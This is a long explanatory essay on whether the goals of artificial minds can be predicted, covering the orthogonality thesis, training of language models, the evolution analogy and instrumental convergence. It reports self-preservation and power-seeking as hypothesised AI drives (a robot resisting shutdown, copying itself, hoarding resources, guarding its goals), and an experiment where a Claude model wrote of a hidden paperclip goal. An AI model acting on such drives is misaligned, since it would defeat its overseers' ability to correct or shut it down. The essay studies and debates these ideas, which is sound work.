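# Why we cannot infer what a new kind of mind will want

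## How we predict what others want, and what is missing for an artificial mind

When we correctly predict what others want, it is usually because their minds resemble ours or because we have known them for years. Artificial intelligence (AI) is a new kind of mind, if "mind" is the right word. It has no evolutionary past, and it is connected to human life through written text. Some researchers expect its goals to be too strange to predict, while others expect them to be close to human goals.

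A goal, or want, is an outcome a system steers toward, whether or not the system feels anything. A final goal is one the system pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is one it pursues because doing so helps it reach another goal. For example, most people want money for what it buys.

If a stranger, a dog and an octopus each spent an hour alone with some food, a hiding place and a way out, the stranger would probably ignore the hiding place, eat only if hungry and leave out of boredom. The dog would eat at once and then wait at the door its owner had left by. The octopus would probably take the food into the hiding place. These guesses could be wrong, but they are informed by what we know of people and animals. An AI system given an hour, a computer with an internet connection and no instructions might do nothing, tidy the files, look for a task or copy itself to another machine.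 Our experience with people and animals gives us little help in predicting which it would do.

We base our guesses about the first three on several kinds of evidence. The stranger has inherited the same appetites from the same ancestors as the observer, has probably grown up in an overlapping culture, behaves in ways anyone can watch, and can answer questions. The dog cannot answer, but it is a fellow mammal, and people have bred it and lived with it for thousands of years. The octopus's line split from ours more than half a billion years ago, so common ancestry lets us predict hunger and the avoidance of injury but little else, and we learn the rest by watching octopuses. Knowledge of the design matters little for predicting animals but is the natural basis for predicting machines. We can predict that a thermostat will turn the heating on at 18 degrees because we know somebody built it to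 do that.

### Two ways of guessing badly

People mostly predict another mind by imagining themselves in its place. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, a page from If Anyone Builds It, the online companion to a book by the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that people do this because a brain cannot simulate another brain neuron by neuron, so it uses itself as the model. The more alike the two minds are, the better this works. Where they differ, it leads to anthropomorphism, the attribution of human traits to something without evidence that it has them.

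In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) quotes Yudkowsky's example of old science fiction magazines, whose covers sometimes showed a bug-eyed alien monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist presumably never asked whether a giant insect would find a woman attractive. He found her attractive himself and treated this as a fact about her alone, when it also depended on his own nervous system. Yudkowsky and Soares point out on their companion page that the magazines never showed the reverse, a man carrying off a scantily clad bug.

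People can easily make the same mistake with AI. In one popular story, machines resent their unpaid labour and take revenge. Yudkowsky and Soares think that advanced AI would probably destroy humanity, but they reject revenge as the reason, because a system can be highly intelligent without the neural machinery that makes people vengeful.

Bostrom even considers the monster a fairly easy case, because an alien that evolved would plausibly have motives about food, temperature, injury, predators and offspring, and a member of a social species might resent free-riders. An artificial mind need not care about any of these. Its only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on a particular island. Bostrom adds that such a goal would be easier to build in than a human-like set of values. That may be true when a programmer specifies the goal, but he was writing in 2012, and nobody specifies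 the goals of today's leading systems that way.

The opposite error is to assume that a machine must be cold, rigid and literal, which Yudkowsky and Soares call mechanomorphism. Their main example is Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, who in 1989 dismissed as ridiculous the idea that a computer would ever beat him. He thought that chess at his level took intuition and imagination, and that a machine had neither. In 1996 he played an early version of IBM's Deep Blue, which gave up a pawn for a long-term positional advantage of the sort he believed no computer could see. Deep Blue searched through so many continuations that the long-term consequences affected its choice of move, even though it had no intuition about pawn structure. Kasparov won that match but lost the next one a year later.

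Applied to wants, this error leads people to imagine a machine that carries out an instruction to a disastrous end because it cannot understand what its owner meant. A system that predicts the world well enough to be dangerous would probably understand this very well. It may or may not act on that understanding, and the coldness of metal is not evidence either way.

### The space of possible minds

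If neither humans nor the stereotype of a machine is a safe model, it helps to ask what range of minds there could be. The computer scientist Aaron Sloman asked this in a 1984 paper, "The structure of the space of possible minds". According to the science writer Ball (2022), Sloman wanted to drop the idea of a single boundary between things with minds and things without. He placed thermostats towards one extreme of the space, but expected it to have many discontinuities and no single scale from less mind to more. In *The Space of Possible Minds*, the AI researcher Murray Shanahan (2018) includes the animals of this planet, extraterrestrials, creatures that could have evolved but never did, and every AI that anyone might build.

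Sloman proposed sorting minds by what they can and cannot do, and Yudkowsky (2008) turned the idea into an argument about prediction in *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*. He points out that all humans share one brain architecture and so form a natural class, while "AI" covers everything else and is no more a natural class than "things that are not ducks". Even if we count only minds whose makeup fits into a trillion bits, there are about 2 to the power of a trillion possible descriptions, a number with some 300 billion digits. Any one of these minds could disprove a claim that all minds do X, or confirm a claim that some mind does.

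The number of possible minds is a good reason to distrust sentences that begin "any intelligent being would". But whether the next AI system will be strange depends on which designs people build and how they build them, and counting the possible designs doesn't show how probable each one is. Bricks can be arranged in vastly many ways, but bricklayers mostly build walls. Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, offers a proof that the space of possible minds is infinite, but the proof equates minds with software. Even if the space is infinite, people might only ever build minds from a small part of it.

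One reader of Yudkowsky's post asked what he meant by a mind, since he counted a human brain as one but not natural selection, and gave no rule for the distinction. Yudkowsky had also noted that humans and petunias share a molecular machine, ATP synthase, and suggested that two AI designs might differ more than a person and a petunia do. Another reader, Phil Goetz, agreed that the space of possible minds is very large but replied that a shared building block proves little about the whole, since every English document contains the word "the" and this does not make *Hamlet* more like an English menu than like a Russian play.

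In *The Space Of Possible Minds*, an essay in *Noema*, the biologist Michael Levin starts from the same picture and draws nearly the opposite lesson. He writes that humans and today's AI systems are two data points among a great many possible minds, yet all active agents share certain features: they perceive and act in goal-directed loops, they can suffer damage, their view of the world is limited, and they desire to know and understand it. Yudkowsky's count should make us wary of universal claims like these. The claims about damage and a limited view look safe, because anything finite that acts in a world will have limits and can break. The claim about a desire to understand is much less safe, because Deep Blue pursued a win very successfully without being curious about anything.

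### How a language model is made

The AI systems at the centre of the dispute are language models, programs that produce text and, increasingly, carry out tasks on computers. Each is a neural network, a very large collection of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that turn an input text into a prediction of what comes next. The developers choose the network's layout and set the parameters to random starting values. Everything the finished model can do, and whatever it wants, comes from adjusting those numbers.

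Pretraining comes first. The network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Its error, or loss, is high when it gave the token that actually followed a low probability:

L(θ) = −log p(next token | text so far; θ)

Here θ stands for all the parameters together. Gradient descent then works out, for every parameter, which direction of change would lower the loss, and moves each of them a little that way:

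θ_new = θ_old − η · ∇L(θ_old)

The gradient ∇L contains the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter, and η is a small step size. The training program repeats this update over an enormous amount of text, mostly written by humans.

Most companies don't publish the details of how they train their models, but *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole process for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle. The larger model has 32 billion parameters. Its main pretraining run used 5.5 trillion tokens, and smaller stages followed that concentrated on mathematics, code and long documents.

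A pretrained network can continue nearly any text in the same style. Anthropic researchers Sam Marks, Jack Lindsey and Chris Olah (2026) stress in *The Persona Selection Model* how much this demands. To continue a story about a man asked to recommend a former colleague for a job he secretly wants himself, the network needs some working model of what each of them wants. In this way it learns to produce many characters, or personas, without being tied to any one.

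Post-training narrows this down to the persona users meet, usually a helpful assistant. In the Olmo recipe, the network first learns to imitate example answers. It then sees pairs of better and worse answers, and gradient descent makes the better one more likely. Finally, it attempts tasks, many of which have answers a program can check, and training reinforces whatever led to success. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study that reused the first two steps, lists 2.1 million example answers and 150 thousand pairs. This is a lot of instruction, but little compared with the trillions of tokens used in pretraining. For the 32-billion-parameter model, Ettinger and colleagues report about 47 days of pretraining, including smaller stages, and about 9 days of post-training.

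No one writes the model's goals in by hand. Developers write the loss, choose the texts and decide which answers to reward. Anthropic goes further than most by publishing a long document on the values it hopes its Claude models will have, but even this document works through training. According to the company's post *Claude's new constitution*, Claude uses the text to generate practice conversations and rank possible responses, and these become training data for later models. The developers have to find out afterwards what the parameters encode.

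### What remains of the usual grounds

A language model has no parents and no history of hunger or predators, so we cannot use common ancestry to predict that it will have the wants that mammals share.

A language model partly shares our culture, and more so than Bostrom's sand-counter or even the octopus, because it has absorbed more human writing than any person could read. For this reason, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude's Constitution*, the document on Claude's values, expect the model's reasoning to draw on human concepts by default. But an anthropologist can learn everything about what a people wants without coming to want it, and one of the main disputes is how far a model's learning goes beyond the anthropologist's.

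Observed behaviour also offers some guidance. People can test a model thousands of times, far more than a stranger would tolerate, and they do find some regularities. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user promises to flip a coin. Heads means a harmless probability puzzle, and tails means a program for poisoning a city's water supply. Asked to continue the user's sentence at the point where the coin lands, the model gave heads a probability of 88% and tails 1%. Across fifty variants, it leaned towards whichever side led to the task it had preferred in earlier tests. The same network before post-training mostly stayed near even odds, so the leaning came from post-training. Such tests cannot guarantee that the leaning would persist in situations unlike any the testers tried.

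A language model can tell us what it wants, which a dog cannot, but its reports are much weaker evidence than they seem. Marks and colleagues describe how Claude, when asked why humans crave sugar, wrote of "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another Claude model, which was running a vending business, told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person in a navy blazer and a red tie. When the researchers began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was making paperclips. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in post-training encouraged this. Paperclips are the stock example in stories about AI takeover, which the model had read. A person who says "I'm hungry" is usually hungry, but a language model can produce the sentence only because it has learned it. Its statements about its wants therefore count as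 evidence only where other evidence agrees with them.

We can predict what a thermostat will do from its design, but knowing how an AI model was trained is not enough to know what values it will have. Developers know the data, the loss and what they were aiming for. Even so, Askell and colleagues warn that training is far from perfect and that any given version of Claude could turn out to have harmful values. They give this as a reason for keeping people able to correct it.

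### Three different questions

Bostrom also describes a way to predict what an agent will seek without relying on its kinship with us or trusting its designers. Some things, such as continuing to exist, help with almost any goal, so even without knowing a capable agent's final goal, we might predict that it will seek them. Whether this works is disputed, but the idea distinguishes what a system will finally want from the means it will use, which people often confuse. What the system will do in a given case is a third question, and answering one of these questions does not necessarily answer the others.

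Everyone knew that Deep Blue's final goal was to win. Kasparov also worked out a good deal about its means. He noticed that it drifted when it had no concrete target to calculate toward, and he adjusted his play, but individual moves still stunned him. With a language model, the action is often easier to predict than the final goal. If someone asks it to fix a fault in a program, we can be fairly confident that it will try, yet have no idea whether it has any final goal behind the attempt. So an AI's actions can be unpredictable even when its final goal is known, or the reverse. Much of the disagreement between the following views is about whether final goals, means or individual actions matter most.

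- Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to produce strange ends that nobody asked for, most likely indifferent to human beings.
- Bostrom holds that almost any final goal could go with almost any level of intelligence (the orthogonality thesis), but that many of the means would be the same.
- Marks and colleagues think that an assistant's wants will be broadly human-like, because the model draws the character it enacts from human writing, though they are unsure how complete this explanation is.
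- Askell and colleagues work on the assumption that deliberate training can instil much of what the makers intend, provided that people can still find and correct the failures.
- Levin expects very different minds to have enough in common, simply as agents in a world, to live alongside one another.
- On a more deflationary view, which Marks and colleagues describe but do not share, today's systems match patterns too shallowly and rigidly for talk of wants to be much use in predicting them.

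## The case that neither intelligence nor training settles what a mind will want

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), and at greater length on its companion site, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that we cannot infer a mind's final goals from its intelligence, and that training does not reliably produce the goals the trainers intended. If they are right about training, we also cannot predict an advanced AI's goals from what its makers rewarded. They also think that a highly capable mind could do without curiosity, boredom or happiness, which they regard as the human way of doing certain jobs.

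### Almost any goal with almost any intelligence

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. He pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where every point is a possible agent. He defines intelligence roughly as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", and much of the later argument depends on that definition.

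The words "more or less" allow for a few exceptions. A very simple system lacks the memory for a very complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that strongly wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is also only about what is possible. In *Orthogonality*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies site, Yudkowsky and Soares note that any method of building AI will make some goals easier to instil than others. So someone can accept the thesis and still expect the next AI system to be friendly.

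The main argument that intelligence doesn't settle what a mind will want starts with a person who has to sell tiny titanium cubes to feed her family. She works out how to make as many as she can, and she keeps going even when she finds cubes boring, because her family still has to eat. A second mind could do the same calculations and act on them directly, with no family to feed and no payment. It would make cubes for their own sake and be just as good at it. Finding cubes boring would give it no more reason to stop than it gives her, because its actions never depended on what is interesting.

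Almost everyone accepts that a clever mind could make cubes for pay, and it is hard to say what would prevent it from using the same skills if making cubes were its final goal. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that pursuing something for its own sake is almost never much harder than pursuing it as a means. One neighbour learns carpentry because she needs a table and another because he enjoys it, and both can become good carpenters. A chess program's skill is also separate from its goal. If someone reverses the sign of the program's score, it will search for ways to lose as thoroughly as it used to search for ways to win. It is less obvious that skill and goals would be so easy to separate in a mind able to think about everything, including its own goals.

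Many people feel that a superintelligence, a mind far beyond the best humans at nearly everything, would find cubes a stupid thing to want. Yudkowsky and Soares answer with a fable about intelligent birds who evolved to feel that a nest ought to contain a prime number of stones. In a conversation about what aliens might be like, one bird is sure that thirteen stones are correct and nine are not, but she sees this as the answer to a question that birds are born asking. She thinks aliens who ignore the number of stones aren't mistaken, because they never asked that question. Similarly, she says an alien could learn to calculate which remarks the birds will find funny without being delighted by any of them.

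The boy-bird then argues that a species rich enough to travel between stars would surely spare the tiny fraction of its wealth needed for correct nests. She replies that correct nests would be no priority at all for the aliens, rather than a low one. She is more hopeful about love and friendship, which seem to her less accidental and might arise in quite a few evolved species. She is less hopeful that they would arise in a machine the aliens might build.

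The fable makes it easy to imagine how our own values might look from outside, but it doesn't show that morality is like nest stones. A reader who thinks cruelty is wrong in a way that a nest of nine stones is not will reply that our belief about cruelty is true, and not just a taste like the birds'.

### Could reason bring every mind to the same values?

In *What might superintelligences value?*, an essay on Oxford University Press's blog, Mulgan traces this disagreement to two eighteenth-century philosophers, David Hume and Immanuel Kant. For Hume, beliefs have to fit the world but desires are beyond rational criticism, so learning more may show you how to get what you want without changing what you want. Kant's followers, as Mulgan describes them, think that some things are worth wanting and others are not, and that rational beings who learn enough will end up wanting the same things.

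Hume did allow facts to change desires, as a reader of the essay objected. Someone who wants gin and learns that the glass holds petrol will no longer want to drink it. But this changes only an instrumental goal, and the question for AI is whether learning could change a final goal.

Mulgan suggests one way intelligence might settle what a mind wants. Understanding the world helps with almost any goal, so a superintelligence would try to understand the universe more deeply than we do. It might discover a God, a cosmic purpose or a reason why the universe exists, and perhaps nobody can know such a thing without coming to care about it. He argues that we can't be confident the universe contains nothing of the kind until we understand it ourselves.

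Müller and Cannon (2021) argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that the usual argument for danger from AI relies on two meanings of "intelligence". When people argue that a superintelligence would escape human control, they mean general intelligence, which is like ours but greater. When they argue that it could have any goal, they mean instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways to reach a given goal. But a being with general intelligence can also think about its goals. For example, an adult playing chess with a small child may reflect that the point of the game is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win.

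Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved Go program. According to those who fear AI, it could work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, that it might rob a bank and bribe its opponent, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Yet supposedly it could never come to think that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, or that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon call this limit arbitrary, since a program that can look beyond the board far enough to plan a robbery should also be able to ask whether winning is worth it.

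The mathematician Olle Häggström replied the same year in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He grants that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal and might sometimes do so. But it would use its present goal to judge whether another goal was better. An AI that wants paperclips and is considering whether to preserve ecosystems instead would ask which choice leads to more paperclips, and the answer will nearly always be to keep wanting paperclips.

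He allows for exceptions. Suppose a stronger AI threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the first AI adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal, and promises in return to maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips. The first AI would then rewrite its goal, because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

Häggström distinguishes being able to consider a claim from being able to conclude that it is true, in response to the idea that there are thoughts the Go program supposedly can't reach. A more intelligent mind can consider the claim that the moon is made of green cheese, but it is less likely to conclude that the claim is true. If "better" means "better for winning at Go", then the claim that keeping promises is better is false, and a clever program will reject it. If "better" means something independent of the program's goal, such as causing less suffering, the program may well agree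 that keeping promises is better and still respond, "Yes, but so what". Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point about their cube-maker, which could get top marks in an ethics exam without its knowledge of ethics affecting what it does.

Häggström argues that intelligence would guarantee good behaviour only if three contested doctrines were all true: that there is an objectively correct morality (moral realism), that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover it (cognitivism), and that any agent that discovers it will act on it (internalism). He doubts that all three hold but doesn't claim to have refuted them. He also admits that his own case is partly circular. He had argued that an AI that gave up paperclips for something worthier could never have had paperclips as its final goal, but this assumes that such stable final goals are possible, which his critics need not accept.

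Bostrom argues that the thesis could hold even if the Kantians are right that moral facts move everyone who fully grasps them. He discusses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pains and pleasures except those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit considers this irrational, but Bostrom replies that the man could still be excellent at prediction and planning, and so very intelligent in the sense the thesis requires. Likewise, a brilliant planner might lack the faculty needed to grasp moral facts, or might have other desires strong enough to override the motivation they produce.

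This defence succeeds largely because of how Bostrom defines intelligence. It shows that a planner without moral understanding is possible, but not that the systems people actually build, which have to reason about nearly everything humans write about, will be planners of that sort. Müller and Cannon's question is still a good one about those systems. Their own argument also has a gap, because it needs to show that an AI that reflects on its goals will be motivated by its conclusions. They acknowledge that an AI might see what is right and lack the motivation to do it, but respond mainly that anyone who relies on this possibility has to defend it. Plenty of people believe they should give more to charity and don't, so the possibility is hard to dismiss.

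Even if minds don't all converge on the same goals, the range of goals they end up with may still be limited. Häggström credits Stuart Armstrong with the idea that an AI revising its goals might settle on one of a limited number of sets of goals, depending on which goals it started with. Forecasting would then be easier than the orthogonality thesis suggests, though someone would first have to find out what those sets are.

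Convergence wouldn't necessarily be good for us, either. Mulgan warns that superintelligences might find a God to whom humans are irrelevant, and that even an AI built to be friendly might reluctantly set us aside for some higher purpose. Häggström cites a passage in Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* on the possibility that pleasure is all that objectively matters. If that were true, an AI that knew it and acted on it would have strong moral reasons to turn all matter, including us, into whatever arrangement produces the most pleasure per kilogram. So even someone who expects every advanced mind to discover the moral truth can't predict what those minds will want without knowing what that truth is.

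### What selection for fitness produced

The orthogonality thesis leaves open whether training could give an AI the goal its makers intended. Yudkowsky and Soares think training can't be relied on to do so. Their book's fourth chapter, *You Don't Get What You Train For*, draws its evidence mainly from human evolution. *IABIED Book Review*, a long post written for the forum LessWrong, retells the book's story of two aliens who look at early humans and try to predict what their descendants will want. One reasons that natural selection favours only the passing on of genes, so humans will care only about that, eating only what nourishes them and having sex only to produce children. The other correctly predicts that humans will have a collection of separate drives that merely went along with passing on genes in the past.

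Spelled out, the argument has these premises:

1. Natural selection shaped humans by a single standard, inclusive genetic fitness, which is success in passing on genes, directly and through relatives.
2. The result was creatures who want sweet food, sex and the company of people they love, all of which went along with fitness in the ancestral environment. Hardly anyone wants fitness itself.
3. When people gained new options, what they wanted and what served fitness came apart. Learning about natural selection did not make them switch to pursuing fitness.
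4. Training also shapes a system by how well it performs on an outside standard. (Whether this is similar enough to natural selection is a separate dispute.)

The conclusion is that an AI will come to want things that correlated with good performance in training. Once it is powerful enough to have new options, it will pursue them in forms nobody trained for.

The examples in the argument show different things. Ice cream concentrates the sugar and fat that our ancestors needed. Sucralose, an artificial sweetener, gives the taste without the calories, so it satisfies the want without providing the benefit. Contraception goes further, because people use it deliberately to prevent the outcome that selection favoured. It is the best example for Yudkowsky and Soares, since the people who use it usually know the biological function of sex and don't mind going against it.

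The book's imaginary chatbot, Mink, illustrates how this might happen with an AI. Its makers train it to delight users so that they keep paying. Mink comes to want something that delighted users provide in training, much as berries provided sweetness. When it is powerful enough to arrange its own conversations, the ones it likes best are strings of nonsense, with puppets in place of people. Training never ruled these out, because no user had talked that way.

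In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), a review of the book, the economist Robin Hanson lists ice cream, sucralose, sex with contraception, and the peacock's enormous tail as cases that Yudkowsky and Soares think would have been very hard to predict. Falk Lieder, commenting on a repost of the review, thinks the human examples were predictable, because any creature with limited brainpower needs quick ways to detect that it has achieved something useful, such as finding food. These detectors will check only a few features, and only as precisely as was needed in the past, so we should expect something new that shares those features to set them off.

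Another commenter, Erich Grunewald, replied that this works for sweeteners but not for the peacock's tail, poetry, chess, comedy or monasticism. Lieder's approach might let us predict that a mind's wants will go astray, but not where they will go. The peacock's tail supports Grunewald's point. Biologists explain such ornaments partly by a feedback between the sexes, in which a peahen who shares the common taste for long tails tends to have sons whom other peahens like, so the taste and the tail grow together. Someone who understood this could have predicted that some ornament would become extreme in some species, but would have had trouble saying which one.

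In one version of the ice cream example, an alien who knows that sugar, fat and salt were valuable to our ancestors guesses that we will crave bear fat with honey and salt. A commenter on *I ate bear fat with honey and salt flakes*, a post by someone who tried it, thought that people predict tastes badly because they put little thought into it and should put in more. This is partly right. An observer who knew only that selection favours fitness could have predicted hunger, lust and care for the young. If she also knew which nutrients had been scarce, she could have predicted that people would overeat rich food once it was plentiful, though probably not that they would freeze it. If she knew how taste receptors work, she could have predicted that some molecule with no food value would taste sweet, but even then she could not have predicted poetry.

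So the forecast improves as the observer learns more about the mechanism inside the creature. AI developers mostly lack that knowledge and, like the first alien, know mainly what they rewarded.

*IABIED Book Review* uses a lottery to explain the book's argument that we can expect an AI's goals to be bad for us without knowing what they will be. You have no idea which number will win, but you can be nearly certain that it won't be yours. If goals that leave room for humans are a tiny fraction of all goals, a process that selects goals imprecisely will probably not produce one of them.

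This argument only works if training picks goals more or less at random, and critics deny that it does. The review cites a parallel from statistics, where infinitely many curves pass through any set of data points and nearly all of them predict the next point badly. By the same reasoning, large neural networks should almost never handle examples they haven't seen, yet they regularly do, because training heavily favours some solutions over others. The reviewer isn't sure how far the parallel applies to goals. One reason for doubt is that developers can see when a network predicts badly on new examples and correct it, but they might be unable to tell during training whether it wants to help people or wants something that merely accompanied helping them.

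### Curiosity, boredom and happiness

In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, another page on the book's site, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a mind could learn about the world without curiosity, so even wants that seem necessary for a mind to work well may not be safe to predict. An animal that never investigated anything would miss facts it needed, so evolution gave animals a drive to explore unfamiliar things. Humans also enjoy exploring and admire it in others. A different mind could instead calculate whether finding something out is worth the effort.

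The quantity it would calculate is the value of information:

value of information = expected result of choosing after learning the answer − expected result of choosing now

Suppose a cube-making machine comes across a discoloured patch of ground. In its experience, one such patch in ten hides titanium worth 150 cubes, and digging uses resources worth 20. Digging without checking would gain it an average of 0.1 × 150 − 20 = −5 cubes, so without more information it should leave the patch alone, which is worth 0. A scan would show for certain whether the titanium is there. The machine would then dig one time in ten, gaining 130 cubes, and leave the patch alone the other nine times, for an average of 0.1 × 130 = 13. The information is worth 13 − 0 = 13 cubes, so the machine should scan if scanning uses resources worth 2 cubes. If only one patch in a hundred held titanium, the information would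 be worth 1.3 cubes, and the machine should move on without scanning.

From outside, the machine would look curious. It would examine odd patches, ignore ordinary ground, and become more selective as it learned which oddities are useful. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence could extend this to information that proves useful for reasons nobody could have predicted, by noticing which kinds of oddity had mattered before. It might also be better than human curiosity at finding useful information. People long enjoyed the story that Thor throws lightning bolts, but students now find the mathematics of lightning boring, though it is far more useful.

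They treat boredom in the same way. A mind that never got bored could still avoid repeating itself forever and missing something better, by calculating when a new option is worth trying. Decision theorists have long studied this trade-off between exploring new options and exploiting the best one found so far, usually with a set of levers that give different rewards. Say one lever always gives 5, and another gives either 10 every time or nothing, with a 10% chance that it is the good one. The unknown lever's expected reward is 1, so trying it once gives up 4 on average. With 99 pulls left afterwards, the chance of gaining an extra 5 on each is worth 0.1 × 5 × 99 = 49.5, far more than the 4 given up. With only 4 pulls left, it is worth 2, which is too little. An agent that does this calculation will try new things early and settle down later.

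As an extreme example, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that wants tasty cheesecake, though they don't expect anyone to build one. It might spend a million years and a whole galaxy's resources trying every plausible recipe, then make the best one over and over until the end of time. No human would choose to do this, and the superintelligence would know that we would be bored in its place, but it wouldn't care.

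The chess program Stockfish beats every human player without enjoying its wins, so skill does not require happiness. Yudkowsky and Soares think we also could not persuade a cube-maker to become a mind that pursues happiness by telling it how happy it would be. It would correctly predict that its happy future self would be glad of the change but would make fewer cubes, so it would decline. We would likewise refuse a pill that made us care only about cubes. A person who had taken the pill would beg not to be changed back, and we would count this as a further reason to refuse it.

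These examples show that a mind could do what curiosity does without the feeling, but not that AI systems will. Exact calculation takes a lot of computation, and Lieder's point about detectors suggests that a system with limited computing power might acquire rough drives of its own. Yudkowsky and Soares think that language models may come to value some useful habits for their own sake, as humans did, and that an AI might end up with two hundred odd preferences instead of one tidy goal. They are more confident that none of these would closely match human curiosity, and they expect a superintelligence to replace any inefficient drive it started with.

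We can still predict fairly safely that a capable AI will investigate its surroundings, because investigation helps with so many goals, but that doesn't mean it will love knowledge.

### Odd tastes and changed descendants

Some readers of the book think the evolution argument proves less than the book claims, because human tastes aren't very strange. Our ancestors needed sugar and fat, and we like ice cream, which contains both. By analogy, an AI trained to help people might end up wanting something only slightly different from helping people, rather than something as strange as puppets that talk nonsense.

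The reply is that ice cream seems normal to us because we are the ones who like it. The right comparison is with what selection favoured, and voluntarily childless couples and monasteries are a long way from that. Still, most people eat real food and raise children, so what we want remains partly tied to what selection favoured. How reassuring this is depends on how much power the AI has. We might never notice a small difference between its wants and ours if it only answers questions, but the same difference could be disastrous if it could rearrange the world to suit itself.

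Hanson objects more broadly that the argument proves far too much, because it would apply to any descendants of ours who change through something like training or selection. We can divide future beings into a small "us" and a large, changed "them". If we can't predict what they will want, and unpredictable wants in powerful beings mean death for the weak, then they will kill us, and we ought to prevent any changed future. Hardly anyone accepts that conclusion about our great-grandchildren.

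Some people told Hanson that AI will change faster than our descendants would. He answered that human culture also changes values quickly, and that he saw no reason to care about clock time itself. Others said that human desires are much less pliable than an AI's, but he thought the difference was much smaller than they supposed. He also doubts that joy is as rare among possible minds as Yudkowsky and Soares believe. He doubts, too, that we can learn nothing about a mind's later wants from its training, and that all our influence has to come at the start. People might instead have a long period in which to see how AI systems behave and reward them accordingly.

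Hanson is right that change alone can't be the problem. But our descendants, unlike an AI, will start with human brains and human parents, which we know a good deal about. Bostrom lists inheritance as one way of predicting what even a superintelligence will want. If someone made a digital copy of a human brain, the copy might keep the person's motives, although copying or later enhancement could corrupt them. Inheritance also helps us predict what our grandchildren will want, but it helps less as our descendants change. So Hanson's objection is stronger for the distant future, when our descendants may differ from us as much as any machine does, than for the next few generations. His last doubt is harder for Yudkowsky and Soares to dismiss, since the danger they describe depends on people losing the ability to correct an AI before they notice its odd wants.

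### Analogies and evidence

Other critics object to the kind of evidence the book offers. *IABIED Book Review* quotes an essay that likens the book's method to theology, with long chains of reasoning about beings that don't exist and parables instead of experiments. According to the essay, the strange AI behaviour the book cites looks more human than alien. Supporters can reply that nobody can experiment on a superintelligence before one exists. That reply is fair for the orthogonality thesis, which concerns what is possible, but weaker for the claim about training, whose consequences people can check in today's systems. If that claim is right, those systems should sometimes want things that correlated with success in training instead of what their trainers intended.

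The book also compares building a safe superintelligence to launching a space probe, running a nuclear reactor and defending a computer network. Engineers can't repair a probe after launch, a reactor can run out of control faster than anyone can react, and attackers look for the one case the defenders forgot. One critic cited in the review replies that neural networks don't behave like rockets. A rocket fails at once if you swap its fuel tank with a fin, but you can often swap neighbouring layers of a language model with little loss. This reply concerns how well a model performs when damaged, and leaves open how easily training could give it the wrong goal.

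Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, finds the book intriguing but inconclusive. He thinks it leaves open how hard it is to give an AI the goals its makers intend, whether an AI with the wrong goals could defeat humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superintelligence. Only the first question is about what a mind will want. On that question, he objects to the comparison with evolution because no engineer watched over natural selection, paused it to check on it, devised tests and made changes.

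Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI weak enough to test safely differs from one that could kill everybody, so methods that worked on the first may fail on the second, just as a test on Earth can't guarantee that a spacecraft will survive near Mars. Kraus asks why the two should differ so sharply. If AI abilities rise gradually, each generation would resemble the one before it, and what developers learned about the wants of one generation would help them predict those of the next.

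## The dispute over whether any mind would seek survival and power

Even if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that we can't foresee what an advanced AI will want for its own sake, we might still foresee what it will want as a means. Someone who knows nothing about the passengers in an airport can guess that nearly all of them want their flights to leave on time, whatever their reasons for travelling. Some researchers argue similarly that almost any capable mind would try to survive and gather resources. Others think these wants come from evolution, and that a machine would have them only if somebody built them in.

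### Means that suit almost any end

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) made an early and detailed case for the first view in *The Basic AI Drives*. He argues that, without special precautions, even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and take resources without regard for anyone's safety. It would not need hatred or a fear of death to do this, because it can't win games while it is off and more computing power would help it win.

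Bostrom developed the idea and named it the instrumental convergence thesis. According to the thesis, some instrumental goals would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists five: survival, keeping one's final goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Omohundro's list is similar.

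An agent has a reason to survive if its final goal extends into the future, because it can usually do more for that goal if it still exists. Many people also value survival for its own sake, but an AI need not. It might not care about staying on any particular machine either, since a program can copy itself elsewhere and let the original be deleted.

An agent has the same reason to keep its final goals that the cube-maker had for refusing to pursue happiness. With different goals, it would do less for what it wants now. Bostrom thinks that for software this reason is even more basic than the reason to survive, but he allows exceptions. An agent might make promise-keeping one of its final goals and let others inspect the change, so that they trust it enough to make deals. It might drop a goal that takes up memory and rarely affects its choices. People also knowingly change their final goals,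 as when someone who isn't fond of children decides to have one, expecting to love it for its own sake. Omohundro adds that a system which measures its own success would protect the measurement from tampering, as long as it wants the success itself and not just a high reading.

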